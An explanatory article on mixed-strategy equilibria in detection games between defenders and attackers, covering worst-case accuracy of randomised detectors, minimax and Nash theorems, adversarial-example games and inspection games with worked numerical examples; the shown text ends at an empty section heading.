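# Mixed-strategy equilibria in repeated detection games, and whether randomised detectors have better worst-case accuracy

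## What is a detection game, and what does worst-case accuracy mean?

A detection game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who must tell manipulated items from genuine ones, and an attacker, who wants the defender to get them wrong. The items may be photographs, essays, bank transactions or intruders in a corridor. Game theory applies because how well a detector or an attack works depends on what the other side chooses. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) uses the term even when the attacker can tamper with the genuine items as well as the manipulated ones.

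The defender has a set of detectors, which are rules that label each item genuine or manipulated. Each detector is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same item the same label. The attacker has a set of manipulation methods, which are ways of altering an item to make a detector mislabel it. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to one side. In the simplest case, the defender's payoff is the share of items labelled correctly and the attacker's is the negative of that share. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) write such a game for image classifiers as a table, with defences along one side, attacks along the other, and the defence's accuracy under the attack in each cell.

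Detection games are worth studying because detectors have different weaknesses. If one detector were best against every method, the defender would simply use it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text and found no single alteration that weakened all nine. The same alteration could weaken one detector and help another. Accuracy on one method is also a poor guide to accuracy on the next. In *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), image detectors that had scored 91–96% on an older benchmark were tested on pictures from current generators. They scored 52–79% on wholly synthetic images and 43–67% on real photographs with local edits, where guessing would give 50%. Those images weren't chosen to defeat a particular detector, and an attacker who chose images for that purpose could lower accuracy further.

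### Matching pennies and the cost of being predictable

Matching pennies is the standard introduction to games of this kind. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and then both reveal their coins at the same time. Even keeps both coins if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ.

A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as always showing heads. If Even always shows heads, Odd can work this out and then win every round by showing tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because for any pair of fixed choices, the losing player would win by showing the other side of the coin.

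The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy, or mix, is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws one at random from it for each play. If Even shows heads half the time, Odd wins half the rounds on average whatever Odd does, and the same is true with the roles swapped. A player who shows heads more or less than half the time loses money to an opponent who notices. For example, if Even shows heads 60% of the time and Odd always shows tails, Even loses 0.2 pennies a round on average.

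Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, give a detection game with the same circularity. Two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. If the sensor is on route 1, the attacker does best to use only route 2. The defender would then do better to move the sensor to route 2, but the attacker would respond by switching to route 1. If the defender doesn't deploy the sensor, the attacker does best to use both routes, and the defender would then do better to cover one of them. The game is not zero-sum (the attacker gains 3 from an undetected intrusion and the defender loses 1), so the circularity does not depend on the two sides having exactly opposed interests.

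The guarantee that can come with an equilibrium matters more to a defender than the equilibrium's stability. In the model of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender's equilibrium mix minimises the largest cost that the attacker can impose. This guarantee holds however the attacker plays, even if the attacker is running an automated script not tuned to the defender's system. By the minimax theorem, in a zero-sum game with finitely many choices, the highest payoff the defender can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the attacker can hold the defender. This payoff is called the value of the game.

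### Worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the expected accuracy of the defender's policy against the attack that is worst for that policy. In an example with invented figures, the defender has two detectors, A and B, and the attacker has two methods.

| Policy | Accuracy under method 1 | Accuracy under method 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Always B | 30% | 80% | 30% |
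| A or B with equal probability | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The mix never reaches A's best-case accuracy of 90%, but it has the highest worst-case accuracy because the attacker can no longer target the weakness of whichever detector is in use.

In general, let the menu be h₁, …, hₙ and let the defender use hᵢ with probability qᵢ. Write x for an item, y for its true label, and a(x) for the item after attack a, which leaves alone whatever the attacker cannot touch. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over items. Then

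Accuracy(q) = minₐ E[ Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{hᵢ(a(x)) = y} ]

Adversarial risk is the expected share of errors under the worst attack:

Risk(q) = maxₐ E[ Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{hᵢ(a(x)) ≠ y} ]

The two always add up to one, so a policy with 60% worst-case accuracy has an adversarial risk of 40%.

Worst-case accuracy is the minimum, over all attacks, of the accuracy averaged over the defender's random choice of detector. The defender may still draw the wrong detector for a given item, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks for a defender who cannot tolerate a single miss.

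### One method for all items, or one for each

The formulas leave open which attacks the attacker may choose from, and the literature divides on this.

A method-choosing attacker picks one manipulation method, or a mix of methods, and applies that choice to all items. The attackers in Rathbun and colleagues' table are of this type. Each of their methods is an algorithm that may alter each image differently, but the attacker chooses the algorithm without looking at the particular image. A more restricted attacker must make the same change to every item. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) mentions a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

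An item-by-item attacker picks the most damaging manipulation separately for each item. The maximum then moves inside the average:

Risk(q) = E[ maxₘ Σᵢ qᵢ · 1{hᵢ(m(x)) ≠ y} ]

where m ranges over the manipulations available for that item. This is the usual definition in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider classifiers that face several types of alteration and argue that, for security, the error rate against this attacker is a more natural measure than the average error rate over the types.

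Mummadi and colleagues prove that the risk from one shared change never exceeds the risk from changes chosen per item, because an attacker who can vary the change can also use the same one every time. This inequality compares the two risks for a single policy, so it does not settle whether a mix beats the detectors it draws from. A mix can beat them against one of these attackers but not the other.

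Suppose that three manipulated photographs arrive, and that the methods fool the detectors as follows.

| Photograph | Method 1 fools | Method 2 fools |
|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | B only |
| Second | A only | A and B |
| Third | neither | neither |

An attacker who must use one method for all three photographs can get two past detector A with method 1, or two past detector B with method 2. Each detector alone therefore has a worst-case accuracy of one third. An equal mix of A and B raises this to one half, because either method fools both detectors on one photograph and only one detector on another, for an expected 1.5 errors out of three. If the attacker can choose a method for each photograph, using method 1 on the first and method 2 on the second fools both detectors on both photographs. The mix's accuracy then falls to one third, the same as for either detector alone.

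The reverse can happen too. In an example with two photographs, method 1 fools only A and method 2 fools only B on the first, while method 1 fools only B and method 2 fools only A on the second. Against a method-choosing attacker, A, B and every mix of them score one half. Against an item-by-item attacker, A and B each score zero alone, but the equal mix still scores one half. So a theorem about one attacker does not necessarily hold for the other.

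### What the attacker knows

Lin and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, neither side sees the other's choice before moving. In the second, the attacker sees which configuration of sensors is in place. In the third, the attacker sees only the probabilities with which the defender chooses among configurations.

Unless stated otherwise, the attacker knows every detector on the menu and the probability of each, but not the draw, which is the detector randomly picked for each item. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption for classifiers. Its attacker has complete access to the system and may query it without limit, but can neither know nor influence the randomness behind a particular label. This assumption is pessimistic about secrecy except that it keeps the draw hidden, and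 mixing helps only because the draw is hidden. In the example with A and B above, an attacker who saw the draw would use method 2 against A and method 1 against B. The equal mix would then average 35%, which is worse than using A every time.

### Drawing a detector and taking a vote

A defender with several detectors could also run all of them on every item and combine the results by a fixed vote or average. This is called a deterministic ensemble, and it is itself a single deterministic detector, so the attacker can study it as one. In a randomised ensemble, the defender instead picks one detector at random to label each item.

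Suppose a defender has three detectors and an alteration fools one of them. A majority vote is still always right, while a detector drawn at random with equal probability is wrong a third of the time. If the alteration fools two of the three, the vote is always wrong, but the random draw is still right a third of the time. Voting therefore does better as long as the attacker cannot fool a majority, and how often that holds depends on the detectors. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of alteration, may be robust to neither. A defender can also combine voting with random selection. Rathbun and colleagues study a version of their game in which the defender draws at random among committees that vote.

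### Two kinds of error, and more than one round

A detector can miss a manipulation or raise a false alarm by flagging a genuine item. A single accuracy figure combines these two errors, which can mislead when manipulation is rare. If one item in a hundred is manipulated, a detector that calls everything genuine is 99% accurate, and no attack on the manipulated items can lower that figure.

Researchers therefore often report the two errors separately. Jiang and colleagues give separate accuracies for real and fake images, and found that many detectors were biased towards answering "real" and so missed fakes. Shill and Nandi found the opposite error, false alarms. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of unaltered human writing, then altered that writing, in some cases only by inserting invisible characters. Several detectors then flagged most of it. *Detection Games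 Under Fully Active Adversaries* uses both classical formulations. The Neyman–Pearson formulation usually caps the rate of false alarms and minimises misses under that cap, while the Bayesian formulation combines both errors into a single expected cost.

All the examples so far describe one round, in which the attacker gets one attempt per item. A defender who labels a million items with a fresh draw for each can read expected accuracy as a long-run average, provided that nothing carries over from one item to the next. That condition fails in a repeated game, because the attacker and the defender can both watch which items passed and adjust. Such learning is usually measured by regret, which is how much worse a player did over many rounds than the best single fixed choice would have done in hindsight. An attacker may also resubmit the same item until the draw is favourable. Gnecco Heredia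 and colleagues rightly treat an attacker who needs only one success in several independent attempts as a separate problem from theirs, since a detector with good accuracy per attempt can still be almost certain to fail at least once over many.

### Better than what?

Published results on whether randomising helps appear to contradict each other. According to *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), a simple mix can improve on any deterministic defence. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which studies classifiers that people try to game, identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best deterministic one. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomised classifier with two labels, there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

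Much of the conflict between these results comes from comparing different things. The 2020 result assumes an attacker who is penalised for altering items, whereas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume one who can alter each item freely within a fixed distance. They also compare the randomised detector with a deterministic one that need not be among the detectors in the mix. It may be a new detector built from them, which is unavailable to a defender who has only A and B and can only choose between them. Whether randomised detectors have better worst-case accuracy therefore depends on the attacker and on the alternative they are compared with.

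## When does a detection game have a mixed equilibrium?

A detection game always has an equilibrium if both sides choose from finite lists, though one or both may have to mix, but it may have none if the lists are infinite. The infinite case matters because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness by any amount within a range, and a defender can give a neural network infinitely many combinations of weights. All the games in this section last one round, and the attacker never sees which detector the defender draws.

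### The finite theorems

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the first minimax theorem. To apply it to a detection game, let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy of detector i against method j. If the defender draws detector i with probability qᵢ and the attacker independently draws method j with probability pⱼ, the expected accuracy is

Accuracy(q, p) = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ pⱼ aᵢⱼ

and by the theorem

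max over q of min over p of Accuracy(q, p) = min over p of max over q of Accuracy(q, p)

On the left, the defender commits to a mix and the attacker responds to it. On the right, the attacker commits first. Moving second can't hurt, so in any zero-sum game the left side is at most as large as the right. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal when both players can mix. A defender who uses the best mix therefore loses nothing by publishing its probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret.

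*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates the conditions as a requirement that the payoff be a bilinear function on two finite-dimensional simplices. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Bilinear means that if one side's probabilities stay fixed, the payoff is linear in the other side's. Expected accuracy meets this requirement because it is a weighted average of the entries in a table.

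Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, dropped the requirement that the game be zero-sum and proved that any game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. In the proof, one combination of mixes, with one mix per player, "counters" another if each player's mix in the first is a best reply to the other players' mixes in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. The set of combinations that counter any given combination is convex, because any blend of two best replies is also a best reply. Payoffs also vary continuously with the probabilities. Given these two facts, Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some combination counters itself.

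In a zero-sum game, where two players have opposed interests, Nash's result and von Neumann's are equivalent, and each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. The defender in a zero-sum detection game therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. This may not hold when the players' interests are only partly opposed.

### Finding the defender's best mix

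Neither theorem comes with a recipe for the mix itself. In the zero-sum case, a linear program supplies one. The defender chooses the probabilities qᵢ and a number v so as to

maximise v
subject to Σᵢ qᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ v for every method j, with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and every qᵢ ≥ 0

The constraints ensure that the mix has accuracy of at least v whichever method the attacker uses, so the largest possible v is the best guarantee. The attacker's program minimises a number w subject to Σⱼ pⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ w for every detector i. The two programs are duals, so by the duality theorem of linear programming the largest v equals the smallest w, and this number is the value of the game.

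Take the two detectors from the earlier example, but let B be right 50% of the time against method 1 instead of 30%.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Detector B | 50% | 80% | 50% |

The best fixed choice is B, which guarantees 50%. Now let the defender draw A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected accuracy is

against method 1: 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q
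against method 2: 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.4q

The first line rises with q and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet:

0.5 + 0.4q = 0.8 − 0.4q, which gives q = 0.375

At that point both lines equal 0.65. Drawing A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625 guarantees 65% accuracy, 15 percentage points more than B alone. An equal mix would guarantee only 60%, because the attacker would use method 2. An error of 0.05 in q lowers the guaranteed accuracy by only two percentage points.

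The attacker's mix comes from the same kind of equation. If the attacker uses method 1 with probability p, then

detector A scores 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p
detector B scores 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p

These are equal at p = 0.5, where both are 0.65. By using each method half the time, the attacker limits either detector, and so any mix of them, to 65%. The value of the game is therefore 65%.

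These are called indifference equations, and they are easy to misread. The defender's probabilities leave the attacker indifferent between methods, and the attacker's probabilities leave the defender indifferent between detectors. In a later paper, Nash gave the general principle that an equilibrium mix uses a pure strategy only if it does as well as any other against the opponents' strategies. Against the half-and-half attacker, the defender would score 65% with B alone, but shouldn't switch to B because the attacker could then switch to method 1 and bring accuracy down to 50%.

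### When mixing adds nothing

A saddle point in pure strategies is a cell of the table that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. If there is one, neither side gains by moving away from it, and the defender gains nothing by mixing detectors. For example, if A's accuracy against method 2 were 85% instead of 40%, A would beat B against both methods. The 85% cell would be a saddle point, and every mix that included B would guarantee lower accuracy than A alone. With two detectors and two methods, some mix guarantees higher accuracy than either detector alone if and only if the table has no saddle point, and the original table has none.

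When the defender has more than two detectors to choose from, the lack of a saddle point is necessary but not sufficient for the defender to need to randomise. If we add a third detector, C, which is right 66% of the time against either method, the table still has no saddle point, because 66% is not the highest figure in either column. But an attacker who uses each method half the time holds A and B to 65% and C to 66%, so no mix can guarantee more than the 66% that C guarantees alone. In this equilibrium, the attacker has to randomise but the defender does not. The defender needs to randomise exactly when the value of the game exceeds what the best single detector guarantees.

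The linear program for the best mix always has a solution that uses no more detectors than there are methods, so a defender with fifty detectors who faces three methods needs to mix at most three detectors.

The results above assume a method-choosing attacker. An item-by-item attacker has many more pure strategies, because each one assigns a manipulation to every item. With k manipulations and N items there are kᴺ, which is still finite, so the theorems hold. The linear program stays manageable if each item x has its own variable tₓ, constrained to be no larger than the chance of a correct label under each manipulation of that item. Maximising the average of the tₓ then takes k × N constraints for the manipulations instead of kᴺ.

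### Too few sensors for a pipeline network

*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) gives a physical example of a finite game. A utility company has a limited number of sensors that its staff can move around a gas or water network. Each sensor detects any attack on certain nearby components, such as pipes, and no attack elsewhere. The attacker chooses which components to damage and wants to maximise the number of undetected attacks, while the defender wants to maximise the number detected. These two counts add up to the number of attacks, so the game is not zero-sum, but it has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

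The result depends on two properties of the network. One is n*, the smallest number of sensors that can watch every component at once. The other is m*, the largest number of components the attacker can pick such that no single sensor location covers two of them. Watching those m* components takes m* sensors, so m* is never larger than n*.

A defender with n* sensors or more can place them once and leave them there. With fewer, any fixed placement leaves some component unwatched, and an attacker who knows the placement can strike that component and never be caught. The worst-case detection rate of a fixed placement is therefore zero. Dahan and colleagues prove that if the defender has fewer than n* sensors and the attacker can make fewer than m* attacks, both sides must randomise in every equilibrium. Both must also use everything they have, and the defender must watch every component with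 some positive probability. With b₁ sensors, the expected share of attacks detected in equilibrium satisfies

b₁/n* ≤ detection rate ≤ min(b₁/m*, 1)

For the lower bound, the defender takes a set of n* locations that together cover the whole network and rotates the b₁ sensors among them so that each location has a sensor with probability b₁/n*. Every component is then monitored with at least that probability. For the upper bound, the attacker spreads the attacks evenly over m* components, no two of which can be covered by the same sensor, so b₁ sensors detect at most a fraction b₁/m* of the attacks on average.

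One of their examples is a network with 23 nodes and 34 pipes, for which n* = 4 and m* = 3. A defender who randomises the placement needs three sensors to detect at least 75% of attacks, because the upper bound on the detection rate with two sensors is two thirds, and the lower bound with three is three quarters. A fixed placement would need four.

The number of attacks does not appear in either bound, and Dahan and colleagues show that the equilibrium detection rate itself is the same for any number of attacks below m*. So the defender can plan for a single attack without knowing how many the attacker can make. This requires a network large enough for the attacker to spread out, and it can fail when the attacker can make more than m* attacks.

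The example also shows that an equilibrium can exist but be impractical to compute directly. For 200 locations and 200 components, with ten sensors and ten attacks, the full linear program has about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ variables. The rotation needs only a smallest covering set. Finding one is also hard in theory, but on 13 benchmark water networks it took under half a second for networks with fewer than 1,500 nodes and components, and about a minute for larger ones. In six of the 13, n* and m* were equal, so the two bounds met and the rotation was an exact equilibrium strategy. In the other seven, its detection rate was at most 6.7% below the equilibrium rate. These figures assume that sensors never miss an attack within their range, but real sensors sometimes will.

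### What goes wrong with infinitely many strategies

The finite theorems rely on each side having a best reply, and on small changes in the probabilities having small effects. Either can fail when the lists are infinite. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mix one player uses, there is a number so large that the mix almost never reaches it. Whichever player chooses second, knowing the other's mix, can name that number and win almost every time, so the game has no value.

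In that game the strategies are unbounded. A jump in the payoff can also prevent an equilibrium. Suppose a detector flags every item with a score of 0.5 or more, and an attacker wants to get an item's score below 0.5 while altering it as little as possible. A score of 0.49 works, but 0.499 takes less alteration and 0.4999 less still, so there is no best attack. Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff jumps so that the game has no value even when both players mix.

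Compactness and continuity rule out these two problems. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and closed, meaning that it includes its own edges. Payoffs are continuous if, whenever a sequence of strategies approaches a limit, the payoffs approach the payoff at that limit. Together these conditions ensure that there is a best reply, not just a sequence of better and better ones.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that a game has a mixed equilibrium if every player's set of pure strategies is compact and Hausdorff (a mild technical condition) and the payoffs are continuous. For two-player zero-sum games, this implies the minimax theorem. The proof extends Nash's argument to infinite dimensions. Glicksberg covers the set of strategies with finitely many small neighbourhoods, applies Kakutani's theorem to the resulting finite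 problem, and then lets the neighbourhoods shrink. Compactness ensures that the approximate solutions gather around an exact one.

Unfortunately, accuracy isn't continuous. As an item crosses a detector's decision boundary, the payoff from it jumps from 0 to 1. Sion's theorem tolerates some jumps. In the version that Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 2. Von Neumann–Sion minimax theorem*, gives, one player minimises a function f(x, y) over x and the other maximises it over y. Both strategy sets must be convex. As y varies, f must be upper semi-continuous, so that its value at a limit point is never below the limit of the values leading up to it. It must also be quasi-concave, which rules out dips between two high points. As x varies, the mirror-image conditions apply. Then

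min over x of sup over y of f(x, y) = sup over y of min over x of f(x, y)

where "sup" is the least upper bound, a level that the player can approach but may not reach. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, quote the theorem with both strategy sets compact, whereas in Delatte's statement only the minimising player's set has to be. That player is then sure to have an optimal strategy. The other may only be able to get as close as desired.

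### Attackers who pay for each alteration

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, both sides have infinitely many strategies. The defender can pick any classifier whose label is the sign of a continuous function, and the attacker can move every item, whatever its label, by up to a fixed distance.

If moving items is free, the game can have an uninteresting equilibrium in pure strategies. For example, the two labels might have bell curves side by side, with the decision boundary halfway between them. The attacker pushes every item towards the boundary by the full distance allowed. Both curves shift inwards, but the best boundary is still halfway between them, so the defender has no reason to move it. This works only because the attacker is willing to make pointless moves, such as pushing an item that is too far from the boundary to cross it.

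The result changes when the attacker is penalised for altering items. The attacker then maximises the error rate minus λ times a penalty, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is either the share of items moved or the average distance moved. The defender minimises the same quantity, so the game is still zero-sum. By the paper's first theorem, it has no pure-strategy equilibrium under either penalty.

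Under the penalty on the share of items moved, an attacker facing a fixed classifier moves only the items close enough to the boundary to cross it. After the attack, the strip on each side of the boundary contains only items that came from the other side, so the defender's best reply is to swap the labels in these strips. The attacker then incurs the penalty for moving items to places where the defender labels them correctly, and would do better to stop. As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

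The paper then claims that the order of moves must therefore matter when neither side can mix, so an attack designed to work against any classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. This would follow with the extra assumption that both sides have an optimal strategy. Without it, a game can lack an equilibrium simply because one side has no best strategy, even though both orders of play give the same value.

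The paper leaves open whether the penalised game has a mixed equilibrium, because the strategy sets aren't compact and so theorems like Sion's don't apply. Its second theorem shows that the defender can gain from randomising whether or not an equilibrium exists. Given any fixed classifier and the attacker's best reply to it, the defender can mix that classifier with its own best reply to that attack. With enough weight on the original classifier, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than the original alone.

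### Attackers with only a distance limit

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let both sides randomise. Their attacker can move each item by up to a distance ε without changing its true label, and can randomise the move separately for each item. The loss, which measures how bad the classifier's output on an item is, must be non-negative, measurable, bounded above and upper semi-continuous in the item.

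Counting errors as 0 or 1 meets these conditions if the classifier's score is continuous and an item exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The attacker who could always get a little closer to 0.5 is then no longer a problem, because landing exactly on the boundary succeeds.

The central step is to describe an attack by its result. Instead of listing where each item goes, Meunier and colleagues consider the distribution of items after the attack. The set of distributions that the attacker can produce is convex, and it is compact if closed balls in the space of items are compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space. The expected loss is linear in the attacker's distribution and linear in the defender's mix. This is the same structure as in von Neumann's theorem, but with infinitely many dimensions, and a minimax theorem by Ky Fan that requires only one side's set to be compact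 completes the proof:

inf over mixes of max over attacks of expected loss = max over attacks of inf over mixes of expected loss

where "inf" is the greatest lower bound. The difference between the two sides of such an equation is called the duality gap, and here it is zero. The lowest risk that a randomised classifier can approach equals the highest risk that an attacker can impose without knowing which classifier is in use.

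The attacker always has an optimal strategy, which is why the equation has "max" and not "sup". The defender may not have one, but Meunier and colleagues prove that it does if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is also lower semi-continuous in the classifier's parameters. But the weights of a neural network can grow without limit, so the set of networks isn't compact unless someone caps them. The error count usually fails the second condition, because a gradual change in the weights can bring the boundary up to an item, where the loss jumps from 0 to 1.

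There is always an approximate equilibrium: for any margin δ above zero, the defender has a mix whose risk is within δ of the value, and the attacker has an exact optimum. For practical purposes this is nearly as good as an exact equilibrium, since we can measure accuracy only to finite precision. If the defender's menu is finite, the risk is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities, so some mix achieves the minimum and the equilibrium is exact. This holds even though the attacker still has infinitely many ways to alter each item.

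Meunier and colleagues prove that randomising gives the attacker no advantage against a given mix of detectors. The attacker can do just as well by moving each item to a single place that is worst for the defender. The attacker still needs to randomise for there to be an equilibrium, because the defender could adapt to an attacker who always moved items in the same way.

For a finite menu, the paper also gives a procedure for finding the mix. It starts with equal probabilities. In each round, it finds the most damaging attack on the current mix, measures how badly each classifier does under that attack, and shifts probability away from the ones that do worst. With L classifiers, a loss of at most M and an attack found to within an error of δ, the best mix after T rounds has a risk within 2δ + 2M√L/√T of the optimum. For ten classifiers, a maximum loss of 1 and perfect attacks, 400,000 rounds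 are enough to guarantee a result within one percentage point of the optimum, though the procedure may converge sooner. The bigger obstacle is finding the most damaging attack, which is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

On artificial two-dimensional data with ten randomly generated linear classifiers, the best mix had a strictly lower risk than the best deterministic classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2 units. This is consistent with the theorem, because a zero duality gap does not imply that mixing helps. Mixing can never raise the best achievable risk, but it may leave it unchanged. It does so when there is no attack, and Meunier and colleagues also show that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the two labels' items lie far enough apart.

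## How do false alarms and costs change the equilibrium?

A zero-sum game is a poor model of detection because checks cost money and false alarms harm honest people. The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that the party under inspection behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. With payoffs that reflect this, a game with finitely many choices still has an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. But the defender's equilibrium mix may no longer have the best worst case, and a single fixed detector can have a better one.

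The games below last one round unless the text says otherwise. The attacker knows the payoffs but doesn't see the draw.

### The inspection game

In an inspection game, checking costs money and the attacker may stay honest. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

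In an example with invented figures, the defender loses 1 by checking, and a check always catches an attack. If an attack goes undetected, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 5. A caught attacker loses 20. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker stays honest | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender checks | −1, 0 | −1, −20 |
| Defender doesn't check | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |

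No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the defender always checks, the attacker stays honest, so the defender would save money by not checking. If the defender never checks, the attacker attacks, so the defender would do better to check.

Let the defender check with probability c. Honesty pays the attacker 0, and attacking pays

5(1 − c) − 20c = 5 − 25c

The attacker does equally well by attacking or not attacking when the defender checks with probability c = 0.2. Suppose the attacker attacks with probability p. The defender's payoff is −1 from checking, whether or not there is an attack, and −10p on average from not checking, so these are equal at p = 0.1. In equilibrium, the defender checks 20% of the time and the attacker attacks 10% of the time. The defender's expected payoff is −1 and the attacker's is 0.

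Doubling the penalty to 40 changes the attacker's equation to 5 − 45c = 0, so checking falls to 11%. Attacks stay at 10% because the penalty doesn't appear in the defender's equation. The defender's payoff also stays at −1, because the extra losses from undetected attacks exactly offset the savings on checks. Reducing the cost of a check to 0.5, however, would lower the attack rate to 5%.

Real checks sometimes miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models this with a probability λ that an inspection catches a violator. In the example, setting λ to one half doubles both equilibrium rates, to 40% checking and 20% attacking. If λ is below 0.2, even checking everything doesn't deter attacks, because the attacker still gains on average.

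### What the equilibrium mix guarantees

Suppose the defender checks 20% of the time but the attacker, for whatever reason, always attacks. The defender's expected payoff is

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2

A defender who always checks gets −1 against any opponent. The defender's equilibrium payoff is therefore also −1, but the equilibrium mix guarantees only −8.2. The best worst-case policy here is to always check, without randomising.

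The mix performs so badly because the 20% depends only on the attacker's payoffs, 5 and −20, and not on the defender's loss of 10. The mix does guarantee that the attacker gains nothing on average by attacking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) makes the same point about a non-zero-sum game that lasts several periods. The inspector's equilibrium strategy in that game is a min-max strategy for the inspectee's payoff, so it limits what the inspectee can gain rather than what the inspector can lose.

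The difference appears even when the attacker is rational. If an undetected attack earns 6 but the defender believes it earns 5, attacking earns 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 on average, so the attacker attacks every time and the defender gets −8.2. In the zero-sum example with detectors A and B, a similar error in the probabilities reduced accuracy by two percentage points.

A defender can partly remedy this if it can make a binding announcement of how often it will check. If it commits to checking 25% of the time, the expected payoff from attacking is 5 − 6.25 = −1.25, so a self-interested attacker stays honest and the defender spends only 0.25 on average. Without the commitment this isn't an equilibrium, because a defender who expects honesty would rather not check. Von Stengel (2016), in the journal version of *Recursive inspection games*, studies this arrangement, called inspector leadership,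 for inspections spread over several periods. In that model, the inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the simultaneous game, and the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. Commitment improves the defender's expected payoff against an attacker who responds to incentives, but it does little for the worst case, which is still −7.75 in the example.

### Ticket inspectors, and when the guarantee returns

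A small change in the payoffs closes the gap. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models ticket checks on public transport, where the fine goes to the inspector's employer. Let the fare be f, the fine b and the cost of checking one passenger e, with e less than b. In equilibrium

probability of a check = f/b
share of passengers who dodge the fare = e/b

If the fare is 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs the operator 1.5, then in equilibrium inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. Doubling the fine halves both rates. A bigger fine makes each catch more valuable to the operator, so checking is worthwhile even with fewer dodgers.

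The 5% mix also has the best worst-case average yield. An honest passenger yields 3 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 2.925 on average, and a dodger yields 0.05 × (60 − 1.5) = 2.925. The worst-case yield is only 1.5 if everyone is checked and 0 if no one is.

Unlike in the inspection game, the operator receives whatever the passenger pays. The operator's payoff is therefore the negative of the passenger's, minus the cost of any check. That cost depends only on the operator's choice, so adding it to the passenger's payoff raises the payoffs from paying and dodging by the same amount and doesn't change which one the passenger prefers. The modified game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria and operator payoffs as the original, so the minimax theorem applies.

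An equilibrium mix is therefore certain to be a worst-case policy in zero-sum games and in games that we can make zero-sum without changing the defender's payoffs. In other games it may be one by coincidence. The inspection game can't be converted this way because the attacker loses 20 from a successful check while the defender gains nothing. If the defender gained 40 from every catch, each of the defender's losses and gains would be twice the attacker's corresponding gain or loss (10 to 5, and 40 to 20). The 20% mix would then give the defender −0.2 whether the attacker was honest or dishonest, which is more than any other policy would guarantee.

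In the ticket model's equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of checks. Avenhaus compares this with Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors recovered only about half their cost in fines. The actual rate of checks was close to the equilibrium rate f/b, so Avenhaus attributes the shortfall to two other causes. Habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, and the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how long passengers travel.

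### False alarms can undo deterrence

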